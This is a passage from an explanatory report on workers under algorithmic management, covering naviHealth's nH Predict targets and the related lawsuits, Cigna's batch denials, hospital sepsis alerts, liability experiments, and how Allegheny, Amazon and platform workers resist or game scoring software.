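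A Meta employee built a similar leaderboard. It ranked roughly 85,000 workers, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to the trade publication HCAMag. That is about 700 million tokens per person. The employee took the leaderboard down after its data leaked, Fortune (2026) reported in April. Some staff had left AI agents running for hours. Meta had told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and had changed its performance reviews to offer the highest performers much larger bonuses.

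It is less clear how much token counts affect appraisals. A Microsoft executive's memo called AI use "no longer optional", but a spokesperson later said that the company did not formally review individual employees' usage, as HCAMag reports. An unnamed insider said that Amazon discouraged managers from judging performance by tokens, according to FeedBagel's *Amazon employees inflate AI tool usage stats amid workplace pressure*, an aggregator's summary and a weak source.

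Employees may inflate their AI use because they know someone is counting it. An engineer at "the Windows maker" told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that they had no interest in the leaderboard but didn't want to appear to use too little AI. Allegheny screeners gave nearly the same reason for accepting scores they doubted.

The damage in these cases is mostly to budgets and to the usage figures. SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, reports that AI costs rose without a matching increase in business value. Usage data like this would mislead a company trying to learn whether AI helps its engineers. The evidence is press reports, many with anonymous sources, and nobody has published an estimate of what share of the tokens was padding.

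### Telling self-interest from help for a client

Changes that cluster just below a cut-off are good evidence that somebody is aiming for a result, but weak evidence of why. A caseworker who altered answers only to help clients would also leave most files alone and concentrate on those that narrowly failed.

Berg and his colleagues found in their 2020 version that low-performing officers manipulated more towards the end of the year. Customers' finances do not depend on the bank's bonus calendar, so an officer who was only trying to correct unfair rejections would have no reason to do it more often in December.

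Later outcomes can also distinguish between the motives. If officers had been helping good customers whom the software had misjudged, those customers should have repaid about as often as others with the same rating. On average, they did not, although some officers may have known something true about a particular borrower. This test needs an observable outcome, which few welfare or child-protection decisions have.

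Researchers can also compare people's private judgments with their official ones. Grissom and Loeb (2017) interviewed principals and asked each to rate three or four of their teachers, with nothing at stake, then compared these ratings with the official evaluations the same principals gave those teachers at the end of the year. A principal who privately rates a teacher highly but officially marks her down to match a poor growth score is complying strategically.

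Motives can be mixed even when the client benefits. A Polish counsellor who steered the answers towards a better profile helped the jobseeker and also saved herself from writing a justification. But the ministry lost a recorded override that would have shown the questionnaire had misjudged someone, and the case was recorded as another that the software had got right.

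## Case reports from health insurers and hospitals

Most of the penalties described so far were mild, such as having to fill in a form or repeat a training course. American health care workers have told journalists about harsher ones, including losing a job for deviating too often from an algorithm's forecasts.

The best-documented example concerns nursing-home care for older people. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some people with disabilities, lets members choose a private plan, called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member, so the insurer keeps more when members use less care. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after three days in hospital.

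### A target of 1 percent

Several Medicare Advantage insurers use a company called naviHealth to manage patients' care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion. The company's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million earlier patients to forecast how long the patient will need to stay in care. Case managers, many of them nurses and therapists, run the software and follow each patient's progress. When naviHealth may refuse to pay, one of its physicians makes the final decision.

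Ross and Herman (2023), two reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained documents that set out case managers' performance goals. In 2022 each case manager had to keep patients' combined stays within 3 percent of the days forecast by the nH Predict software, and in 2023 within less than 1 percent. Former employees told STAT that case managers who missed the target risked discipline, and possibly dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

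One case manager had 27 patients when STAT visited, and the software had just forecast 17 days for one of them. If all 27 had that forecast, the total would be 459 days, and a 1 percent allowance would be about four and a half days. One patient who needed another week because of an infection would exceed it.

A limit on the group total resembles Frankel's hiring contract, in which a manager could balance a low-scoring hire with high-scoring ones. A case manager could balance a long stay only with patients who left earlier than forecast, and she had little control over how fast people recovered. Suppose the forecasts were right on average, every patient stayed exactly as long as necessary, and individual stays varied around the forecast with a standard deviation of eight days. The total for 27 patients would then exceed the 1 percent limit by chance about 46 percent of the time.

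The 2023 goal also counted "short stays", in which a patient soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. Including short stays lowers the total, so the target may have tightened less than the two percentages suggest. Counting them also meant that when a patient fell ill again and returned to hospital after three days, this left room within the target for another patient to stay longer.

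### How case managers responded

Former case managers described having to choose between their job performance and conscience. They said the company refused most of their requests for longer stays and that some colleagues hardly dared to ask, which is strategic compliance if those colleagues believed their patients needed the extra days.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals that included the length-of-stay target. The company had first put her on a performance plan. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload. Her account is evidence that the target counted against her, but it does not show that the company would have fired her for missing the target alone.

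In 2021, before the 3 percent target appears in the documents, some employees complained openly in internal messages that the company had stopped paying for patients whom they had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of the patients still needed antibiotics through a drip. A supervisor replied that one physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company later told STAT that it was unaware of these complaints. The objections had no effect because the physician above the case managers did not accept them.

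Managers also tracked how often patients appealed, since an appeal usually added several days to a stay. Lynch's supervisor told her that her appeals were too high. Another former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the company could start another review. Appeals are one of the few ways to find out that a denial was wrong, but they counted against the employee who handled the case.

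A training document covered how case managers should respond when a nurse thought a patient could not safely leave. They were to explain that the forecast was based on similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the document was meant to draw out evidence that would justify a longer stay. The question could do that, because the nurse may know things about the patient that the forecast does not reflect. Case managers said that in practice the talking points glossed over differences between patients.

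Some of the refused extensions may have been unnecessary. Nursing homes have a history of keeping patients longer than necessary, and one former coordinator supported the software because patients usually want to go home and are at less risk of infection there. Lynch recalled a man who could not yet climb his stairs after knee surgery, but she said Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay. NaviHealth has published no study of how accurate its forecasts are, so outsiders cannot tell how often case managers were right to disagree.

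Even an accurate forecast of a patient's length of stay would have been a doubtful standard for care. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that people leave nursing homes for reasons other than recovery, including running out of money. Software trained on past stays bases its forecasts on when similar patients left, which may have been before they were ready.

### The company's reply

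NaviHealth has consistently denied that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A spokesman said in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* (2023) that the tool's forecasts "are estimates only". The company told STAT that the 1 percent target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to the care of any individual patient. It said supervisors would look more closely at the reasons if a case manager missed the target.

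The fullest version of the reply is UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which two executives supported with sworn statements. According to the memorandum, naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators (its current name for case managers and similar staff) and about 122 physicians. Coordinators may approve care but may not deny it. Physicians make every denial by applying Medicare's criteria to each patient, without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to plan patients' discharge and to help set the date of the next review, although according to the memorandum they use their own clinical judgement to set the schedule.

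The company's statement about physicians and the former employees' statements about the target could both be true. Suppose the software forecasts 17 days for a woman with a broken hip, and a coordinator reviews her case on day 17. If the coordinator approves another week, those days count against the coordinator's target. Referring the case to a physician who ends the coverage avoids this. The physician might never look at the forecast, but he would be deciding the case on the forecast date because the target gave the coordinator a reason to refer it. He could still correct a bad referral by reading the file carefully.

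In sworn statements, the company says coordinators can approve a longer stay themselves, but the former case managers described asking for extensions that others refused.

An older case suggests that physicians sometimes used the forecast. In 2019 the software predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. According to records that STAT obtained, a naviHealth physician cited that number in arguing that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". Walter had a different insurer, and the events took place before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, so her case does not disprove the company's description of its current practice.

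### Lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana

The estates of two Wisconsin patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth on the day STAT published its story about the target. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate from the forecasts. This presents as general practice what STAT had reported as a risk of discipline. The complaint cites STAT as its source, so the lawsuit is not separate evidence that managers punished people.

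A month later, two members of plans run by Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, made nearly identical allegations in a *Class Action Complaint* (2023). They also alleged that Humana had worked with naviHealth to set the 1 percent target, citing the same STAT article and noting that Humana used the same software. Humana replied that only physicians make its denials.

The UnitedHealth complaint is best known for its claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. The plaintiffs inferred this from the share of denials that they believed had been reversed on appeal. That share depends on who appeals, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. In 2023 patients contested about 12 percent of Medicare Advantage plans' denials of advance approval and won more than 80 percent of those appeals, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial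 Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Appeals therefore reversed at least 96 of every 1,000 denials, while about 880 were never appealed. Even when a reversal shows that a denial was wrong, the software's forecast may still have been accurate.

Federal investigators found that insurers overturned 97 percent of the appealed nursing-home denials that naviHealth had processed, compared with about 95 percent of appealed nursing-home denials in general. The gap is small, so the high success rate of appeals may reflect how the whole industry handles nursing-home care more than anything particular to naviHealth.

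The main claims have different kinds of support.

| Claim | Source | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Case managers had a target of under 1 percent | Internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman | The company confirms the target but disputes how it used it |
| Missing the target risked dismissal | Former employees, repeated in both complaints | No court has ruled on it |
| The software replaced physicians in denying care | Both complaints | The companies deny it, and no court has ruled on it |
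| The software is wrong 90 percent of the time | UnitedHealth complaint | Inferred from appeals, not measured |

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two claims about the insurance contract proceed, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). UnitedHealth's plan documents promise that clinical staff and physicians will make decisions about care, and the plaintiffs say that software made them instead. Tunheim did not rule on whether this was true.

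A later ruling in the same case addressed the plaintiffs' request for records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its staff. UnitedHealth offered the criteria it used to assess physicians but objected to releasing the coordinators' targets. It argued that because coordinators cannot deny care, their targets could not show that physicians relied on the software. It also cited an earlier case in which a court found it too speculative to argue that bad performance reviews push employees into misconduct.

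A magistrate judge disagreed in March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) described documents about coordinators as "directly relevant" and required the company to produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for coordinators and physicians going back to November 2017. The judge postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. If the records become public, they could show how many coordinators the company disciplined over the target, which a handful of interviews cannot establish.

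The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase is weak evidence about the target, because naviHealth took over much of the review process at the same time and the rate covers some types of facility where the company says it has never used the software.

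By early December 2026 neither court had decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of all affected members. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the UnitedHealth plaintiffs until 31 December to request permission to do so and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. UnitedHealth had asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that regulators have approved. The plaintiffs want damages for overpaid premiums, and they argued in August that the company had raised the defence too late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026).

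Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings let the members' claims against Humana proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI*. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky set a deadline of 15 October 2026 for the request to represent other members and gave Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond (*Order*, 2026).

### Speed at Cigna

Reviewers can also approve a system's output when they face no penalty for disagreeing. The insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to flag claims where the test or procedure was not on its list of those acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. A Cigna doctor then signed the denials in batches. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong of ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Members sued, and HEALTH CARE un-covered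 cites a similar rate from their complaint, about one claim a second.

Reviewing 300,000 claims takes doctors 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. At the faster pace, doctors had no time to open a file and form their own opinion, so no threat was needed to keep them from disagreeing with the software. Removing a penalty for overrides would therefore change little at Cigna, but allowing more time might. Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for routine claims and does not stop anyone from getting care, because the review takes place after treatment. However, a denial can still leave the patient with the bill.

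Time was short at naviHealth too. The case manager with 27 patients had recently been handling 40, and said it was impossible to process every case correctly. Even without the 1 percent target, someone with that caseload might not have questioned the forecasts.

### Nurses and the alerts they must answer

The naviHealth documents prove that a large company set a target for following an algorithm, and they give its exact wording. They don't show how many other employers set such targets or how much a target changes the average decision. STAT's story about the target relied on interviews with three former employees of a company that now has about 2,000 coordinators, and people who left unhappy are more likely to talk to reporters. A survey is needed to find out how common these pressures are.

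Hospitals use software to warn nurses that a patient may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Lisa Bannon, Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes how Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, responded to one of these alerts. Beebe needed a doctor's approval to dismiss it, and she said she would face discipline if she overrode it and turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, although the test carried a small risk of infection.

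Needing permission puts a burden on every override, while discipline penalises only the wrong ones. On the scale used in the earlier examples, a correct decision is worth 10 points more to the reviewer than a wrong one. If a nurse loses 2 points by having to ask a doctor, she needs to be 60 percent sure that the alert is wrong before overriding it. If she needs no permission but would lose 4 points through discipline for a wrong override, she has to be 58 percent sure. If both apply, she has to be 67 percent sure.

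The discipline that Beebe described also applies only to nurses who override an alert. A nurse who takes an unnecessary blood sample because of an alert has followed the protocol. The patient bears the discomfort and expense, and the hospital records that its staff acted on the alert.

Having to get permission to override an alert is not always a penalty, since a second opinion can stop a nurse from dismissing a correct alert or support a nurse who is right to override one. Hart, the emergency nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient, prevailed because a physician happened to overhear the argument. A nurse on a night shift with no doctor nearby may find it easier to follow the protocol.

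National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, published a survey of 1,042 nurses in 2023. About 24 percent said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in their patients' interest. Of those nurses, 17 percent said they were allowed to override it, 31 percent said they were not, and 34 percent said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. Roughly 160 nurses therefore could not override the algorithm on their own.

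The union ran a larger survey in 2024, with more than 2,300 responses. Half of the nurses said their employer used software to score how much care patients needed, and more than two-thirds of those nurses said the scores did not match their own assessment.

These surveys show that many nurses have run into such rules, but they aren't a reliable measure of the rate across the profession, because nurses who have had a bad experience with an algorithm have more reason to answer. The union also had an interest in the result, since it was campaigning against the spread of AI in hospitals and for laws protecting nurses who override it. Nobody checked whether the nurses or the scores were right. A nurse's assessment can differ from a staffing score because the software missed something, or because the nurse is overworked and wants another colleague on the shift. A better survey would draw nurses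 at random from licensing records and ask what happened the last time they overrode an alert.

### When doctors get more of the blame

Doctors usually have the authority to override software, but they may be sued if a patient is harmed. Few courts have yet decided such cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical ones.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read about a physician who received drug dosage advice from an AI system and whose patient came to harm. The researchers varied whether the AI recommended the standard dose or an unusual one, and whether the physician followed the advice. Participants then judged whether the physician's decision was reasonable.

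When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged a physician who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, participants did not similarly favour physicians who rejected it and gave standard care. Tacconelli and her colleagues later found much the same pattern in a chemotherapy experiment with American laypeople.

The radiology experiment by Bernstein and his colleagues tested missed diagnoses instead of a choice of treatment. In both the brain bleed case and a lung cancer case, participants blamed the radiologist most when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. They were more lenient when the researchers told them how often the AI made mistakes. A radiologist who ignores repeated false alarms has a better excuse if the jury knows most alarms are false.

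| What the AI did | What the doctor did | Blame when the patient was harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the standard dose | Gave an unusual dose | More than for accepting the advice |
| Recommended an unusual dose | Gave the standard dose | About the same as for accepting the advice |
| Found a brain bleed | Reported no bleed | More than with no AI |
| Missed the bleed | Also missed it | Slightly less than with no AI |

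In these experiments, following the AI never attracted clearly more blame than contradicting it, and contradicting it sometimes attracted much more. Doctors who worry mainly about lawsuits therefore have a reason to agree with the software, and in radiology they have a particular reason to act on anything it flags.

The radiology figures give a rough idea of how far this might move a decision threshold. Suppose the harm to a radiologist from missing a bleed is proportional to the share of participants who sided with the patient, which was about 56 percent with no AI, 73 percent when the AI had found the bleed and 50 percent when it had missed it. Suppose also that the harm to her from an unnecessary second scan is 5 on the same scale. With no AI, she orders a second scan when she thinks the chance of a bleed is above 5/(5 + 56), or about 8.2 percent. That threshold falls to 6.4 percent if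 the AI has flagged a bleed and rises to 9.1 percent if it has found nothing.

The AI's finding should change a doctor's estimate of the chance of a bleed, because it is evidence about the patient. Fear of a lawsuit further affects her decision to scan. She would scan a patient with a 7 percent chance if the AI had raised an alarm, but not if she had reached the same estimate alone. She would skip the scan for a patient with a 9 percent chance only because the AI had found nothing.

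The experiments leave out much of what happens in a real lawsuit. Jurors hear expert witnesses explain what a competent doctor would have done, they discuss the case with each other, and many disputes settle before trial. Participants also read only about patients who were harmed, and no jury considers the many patients who did better because their doctor overrode a bad recommendation.

### The moral crumple zone

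The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named a related problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame when the system fails, even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

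One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although the information they had in the control room about a stuck-open valve was misleading. Another is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the plane's speed sensors iced over, and the crew suddenly had to take control in a situation they had little practice handling because of automation.

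Some of what happened at naviHealth fits this description. Families shouted at Lynch when their relatives lost coverage, and she told them she was only a messenger. Managers had set the target and the software had produced the date, but Lynch was the one who dealt with the families. UnitedHealth also points to a person in its legal defence, where its main argument is that a physician made each denial.

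The lawsuits fit Elish's description less well, because the patients sued the companies and not the case managers or physicians. Malpractice cases come closer, since the plaintiff can sue the doctor who read the scan. But Bernstein's experiment had only the radiologist as a defendant, so it cannot show whether using an AI takes blame away from the hospital that bought it or the company that made it.

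Elish identifies a risk from the histories of a few accidents but does not measure how often it occurs. The risk is greatest where a person has formal authority to override a system but too little time or information to use that authority. A Cigna doctor who signed a batch of PxDx denials was officially responsible for each one, even if she knew little about the patients.

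## Interviews and fieldwork on workarounds, quiet non-use and refusal

Hart, the emergency nurse who would not give fluids to a dialysis patient, refused aloud in front of colleagues, but most refusals are quieter. Workers can ignore a system's output, delay using it, work around it, join colleagues in pressing managers to switch it off, file a grievance, strike, or leave. Employers' records usually miss the quietest of these responses, because software can log an override but not whether anyone read a score. Researchers find them by observing and interviewing workers.

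### Scores that change nothing

Angèle Christin, who studies communication at Stanford University, did fieldwork at several web journalism and criminal justice sites for *Algorithms in practice* (2017). In both fields she found a gap, which she calls decoupling, between the intended and actual effects of algorithms meant to guide professional decisions. Journalists and legal professionals protected their daily work from the algorithms by dragging their feet, gaming them and openly criticising them.

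Foot-dragging means doing what the rules require so slowly or minimally that little changes. For example, court staff might fill in a risk questionnaire only after the lawyers have settled what they will ask for. Each file would still contain a score, so the court could truthfully report that staff had used the tool in every case.

An agreement rate would not reveal this kind of non-use. Suppose a judge never reads the tool's scores, and she and the tool each favour release in 70 percent of cases. If their choices were unrelated, they would still agree in 58 of every 100 cases, on 49 releases and 9 detentions. The real figure would be higher because both would respond to facts such as a long criminal record.

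Christin also studied police and criminal courts with Sarah Brayne of the University of Texas at Austin. The two found that workers in both settings resented predictive algorithms because they feared losing their skills and being watched more closely by managers. The workers responded by foot-dragging and obscuring data. Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive software moves discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of an organisation. The Polish counsellors who steered questionnaire answers instead of changing a profile fit this pattern.

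Workers in different workplaces can react differently to similar software. Christin's book *Metrics at Work* (2020) compares a French and an American news site that both tracked their readership. According to Bastin's 2021 review of the book, *Le public et ses algorithmes*, the French editors seemed more sensitive to click counts than the Americans. The book covers only one site in each country, so the comparison can't separate national habits from those of a particular newsroom.

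### Working out a secret score in Allegheny County

Allegheny supervisors could easily ignore most scores, because they needed an override only to screen out a case that scored 18 or more. Kawakami and colleagues watched one supervisor screen out a case that scored 13, partly to spare caseworkers an unnecessary investigation. The same supervisor said they sent mandatory cases for investigation against their own judgement because of organisational pressure. Caseworkers sometimes complained about these investigations, which the supervisor could not easily explain because caseworkers did not see the score.

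When the same person responds differently under a different rule, that is better evidence of strategic compliance than a general complaint about the tool. It is still one person's account, and they may also have responded differently because a score of 19 seemed more alarming than a 13.

The county publishes documents about how the tool works but deliberately told its staff little, because the designers feared that staff would manipulate the inputs. Staff experimented instead, betting informally on what a score would be and running the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's records mattered. They could not change much without spoiling the case record, because the tool reads the saved referral.

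Running the tool twice is a workaround for the secrecy and isn't necessarily gaming. One high score seemed to come mainly from including a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Rerunning the tool without him may give a fairer score, but leaving out a father who still visits would give a misleading one. A log of repeated runs would look the same in both cases.

The experiments gave staff a partly accurate picture of how the tool scored families. They believed, correctly, that earlier reports about a family raised its score. They also believed that listing more people raised it, which was true of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but the number of children had a negative weight. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change to the inputs. Secrecy did not stop staff from testing the tool, and it left them with some false beliefs about when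 to trust it.

Staff had a form for objecting to a score, but several stopped using it. When they did get a reply, it usually explained why the score was right. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one said. Staff also discussed the tool critically with colleagues less often than before, and thought they had become less likely to disagree with it.

They had not entirely stopped disagreeing. According to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), supervisors "regularly" override the default decisions.

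### Amazon managers and the staffing software

In July 2026 Business Insider reported, based on internal documents and Slack messages, that some Amazon warehouse managers were resisting software that decides where employees should work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the report in *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026). One program calculates how many people each area needs, and another, Full Facility Load Balancing, recommends moving people between areas. It rechecks staffing every few minutes, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026).

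Managers repeatedly ignored the recommendations. Amazon's documents also describe overstaffed areas, edited time records that hid hours, and managers' use of loopholes in the rules. Shortly after Amazon first tested enforcing the recommendations, one manager asked for enforcement to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed to pause it within minutes. Other managers asked to be able to turn it off themselves.

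The managers complained that the software overreacted to brief dips in package numbers, moved people out of areas that urgently needed them, and stopped managers from reassigning idle staff. One manager said automatic moves left packages circling the warehouse instead of going through the first time. Another asked whether the software knew that a tall, heavy man called Henry was much better at catching up on a backlog than Henrietta, who was 67 and weighed under 100 pounds.

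Suppose that moving a worker to another area and back takes ten minutes. The move is worthwhile only if the first area can spare her for longer than that. If the software recommends a move whenever work dips, it will be right about the long dips and wrong about the short ones. A manager who knows that a late lorry is about to arrive can tell that a dip will be short, and this kind of private information justifies an override.

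But some managers also wanted to keep extra workers to protect their own area's productivity, even if another area needed them more. Hiding hours in the time records is also hard to explain as an attempt to correct the software, because an honest correction does not require false data. The reported messages don't show how many of the overrides had each motive.

Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations alone would not change managers' behaviour, and blamed manual changes and old habits for undermining the software. They planned to track overrides more closely and limit how far managers could depart from a recommendation. Their end goal for 2026 was enforcement, and they planned to judge success partly by a fall in manual changes to staffing.

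An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that the premise of its report was wrong. The spokesperson said that the company was testing the software in a small number of American warehouses and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. According to the spokesperson, the quoted planning document was an early one that did not reflect how the system now works, and the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. The spokesperson also said that the Slack channel had only a few managers in it and was for collecting feedback on the pilot. El HuffPost's Spanish article *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports much the same reply.

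Both sides may be describing the same pilot accurately. Managers have the final say if they can have enforcement paused, even if the company plans to limit overrides later. The July accounts could not show whether Amazon kept the limits after the pilot, which anyone judging the plan would need to know.

Amazon also argued in one of its documents that it could not meaningfully measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing the recommendations. This is partly right, because if the software recommends 20 packers, a manager keeps 24 and the shift finishes on time, nobody learns whether 20 would have been enough. But if Amazon enforced 20 everywhere, it couldn't tell whether the manager's 24 would have been better. Enforcing the recommendation on a random selection of shifts and letting managers decide on the rest would answer both questions.

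### Collective pressure and grievances

The Slack messages are a mild form of collective pressure, since managers could see one another's complaints and ask for the same thing. Staff can also organise more formally, as when more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *AI Open Letter*, which asks the company's leaders to roll out AI more responsibly. The letter is about Amazon's use of AI in general, so it is evidence that employees will object publicly, but not that they object to scoring.

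Hourly warehouse workers have less room to contradict the software that monitors them. Amazon used handheld scanners to record its warehouse workers' "time off task", according to Privacy International's *Amazon tracks warehouse workers' "time off task"*. The total could include time spent in the bathroom, talking to colleagues or going to the wrong place. Managers had to question the person with the most time off task about each unproductive period, and discipline them where appropriate. Workers who thought the record was misleading could only explain themselves to the manager questioning them.

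These rules became public through documents filed with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles union disputes, in a case about a warehouse on Staten Island, New York. Workers there voted to unionise in 2022. The filing links scoring to organised conflict, but the vote does not show how much scoring mattered to the workers, who also had pay, safety and hours to think about.

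Strikes are even harder to attribute to scoring because they usually combine several demands, and a settlement may address only some of them. To measure how much scoring contributed, researchers would need to ask members before the vote which demands would be enough on their own to make them strike.

### Cutting back and leaving

Freelancers on online platforms can withdraw without resigning. For *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) spent more than three years studying a platform that matched freelancers with clients, using interviews, archival data and his own observations as a registered user. Nearly every freelancer had a rating close to five stars, so the ratings did not help clients choose. The platform replaced the ratings with a score whose formula it kept secret.

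Some freelancers then saw their scores fall after a project in which nothing seemed to have gone wrong. Even the most successful could not work out how the scores were calculated, and there was no way to appeal. Some experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others limited their activity on the platform.

Freelancers' responses depended on how much they needed the platform and whether their score had fallen. In *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021), Rahman writes that those who relied on the platform and had lost points tried to move clients off it, although it could suspend them for doing so. Those who did not rely on it looked for work elsewhere, but no other platform offered the same access to clients. The platform earned nothing from work done outside it, so it lost business because of a score meant to improve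 its service.

Unlike a reviewer who overrides a recommendation, the freelancers could not simply comply, because the platform did not tell them what it wanted. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, another study of platform work, describes how companies have reduced managers' role in evaluating workers by using algorithms to collect and apply customers' feedback. A worker with an unfair score may therefore have no supervisor who saw the job and could correct the score.

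Ordinary employees leave too, but their departures are hard to interpret. The New York Times' *The Amazon That Customers Don’t See* (2021), based on interviews with nearly 200 current and former employees, reported that turnover among Amazon's hourly workers was about 150 percent a year. Some may have left because of how Amazon tracked them, but low pay, injuries, tiring work and better offers elsewhere would also raise turnover.

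### What makes refusal more likely

Few of these studies compare similar workers under different conditions, so they support only rough conclusions about who refuses. The consequences people faced differed greatly.

| Workers | What some of them did | What it could cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny supervisors | Ignored scores below 18, sometimes overrode higher ones | A written justification and scrutiny at a monthly meeting, for the higher scores |
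| Amazon managers in the pilot | Ignored recommendations, asked engineers to stop enforcement | Closer tracking and tighter limits later |
| Freelancers on Rahman's platform | Experimented, cut back, took clients elsewhere | A lower score, lost work or suspension |

Professional standing seems to help workers resist. Amazon's warehouse managers got enforcement paused within minutes. By contrast, PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers* describes a system called ADAPT, used in the company's Canadian warehouses, that could automatically identify hourly workers for dismissal if they missed shifting targets. But Amazon also needed the managers' opinions to improve a pilot, whereas ADAPT was already part of how it ran its warehouses. High standing also does not always lead to refusal, since the French editors in Christin's study had considerable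 freedom and still paid attention to clicks.

There is less evidence on union cover. A union can represent a worker and make her harder to dismiss, which should make refusing less risky. But Amazon's managers got what they wanted without a union, and American labour law generally excludes supervisors from union protection. Testing the effect would require comparing unionised and non-unionised workers who use the same software, and none of these studies does so.

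Workers can contest an error more easily when they can see it. A warehouse manager can point to packages going round in circles, and an Allegheny screener can say that two parents are reporting each other out of spite. The freelancers couldn't point to anything because they did not know what had lowered their scores. Fast-food workers may have a similar problem. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *How fast-food workers are being ranked and reprimanded with AI* quotes Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the privacy campaign group, who called scoring workers on warmth "sort of pseudoscience" and warned that it could penalise people for accents or disabilities. Her warning is about a risk, not a measured effect. A cashier who suspected that her accent had lowered her score would need her colleagues' scores to prove it.

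How much a worker loses by being dismissed also matters, and it changes with the labour market. Fortune (2022) reported that when Amazon was short of warehouse staff, managers joked that it did not matter what workers were written up for, because the personnel department would waive the write-ups. The illustrative model of an override penalty shows how this could encourage refusal. Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 points more to a worker than a wrong one, and she would lose 40 points if dismissed for an override. If dismissal were certain, she would never override. If the employer waived nine dismissals in ten, her expected loss would fall to 4 points, and she would override whenever she was more than 70 percent sure that the system was wrong.

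Refusal can also be less useful to the employer when workers can leave easily. A freelancer with other clients can leave without explaining why, and the platform learns only that she has become less active. A freelancer who depends on the platform has more reason to complain, but also more to lose by complaining.

### Resistance to change or information about errors

Amazon's planners treated overrides mainly as a habit to overcome, while the managers said they were correcting mistakes. Firmer rules may help if the planners are right, but they would block useful corrections if the managers are right.

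A manager's overrides can help locate a system's errors even when most of those overrides are wrong. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and she overrides six of the wrong ones and nine of the right ones. Most of her overrides make things worse, so her employer might call her stubborn. But 40 percent of the recommendations she overrides are wrong, compared with under 5 percent of those she accepts, so engineers looking for errors should start with her overrides.

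By contrast, a manager who simply dislikes the software might override 30 recommendations at random. On average, she would catch three of the errors and reject 27 correct recommendations. The expected error rate would be 10 percent among both the recommendations she accepted and those she overrode, so her overrides would not help locate the errors. An employer can tell the two managers apart by re-examining a sample of accepted and overridden recommendations to see whether each manager overrides wrong ones more often than right ones.

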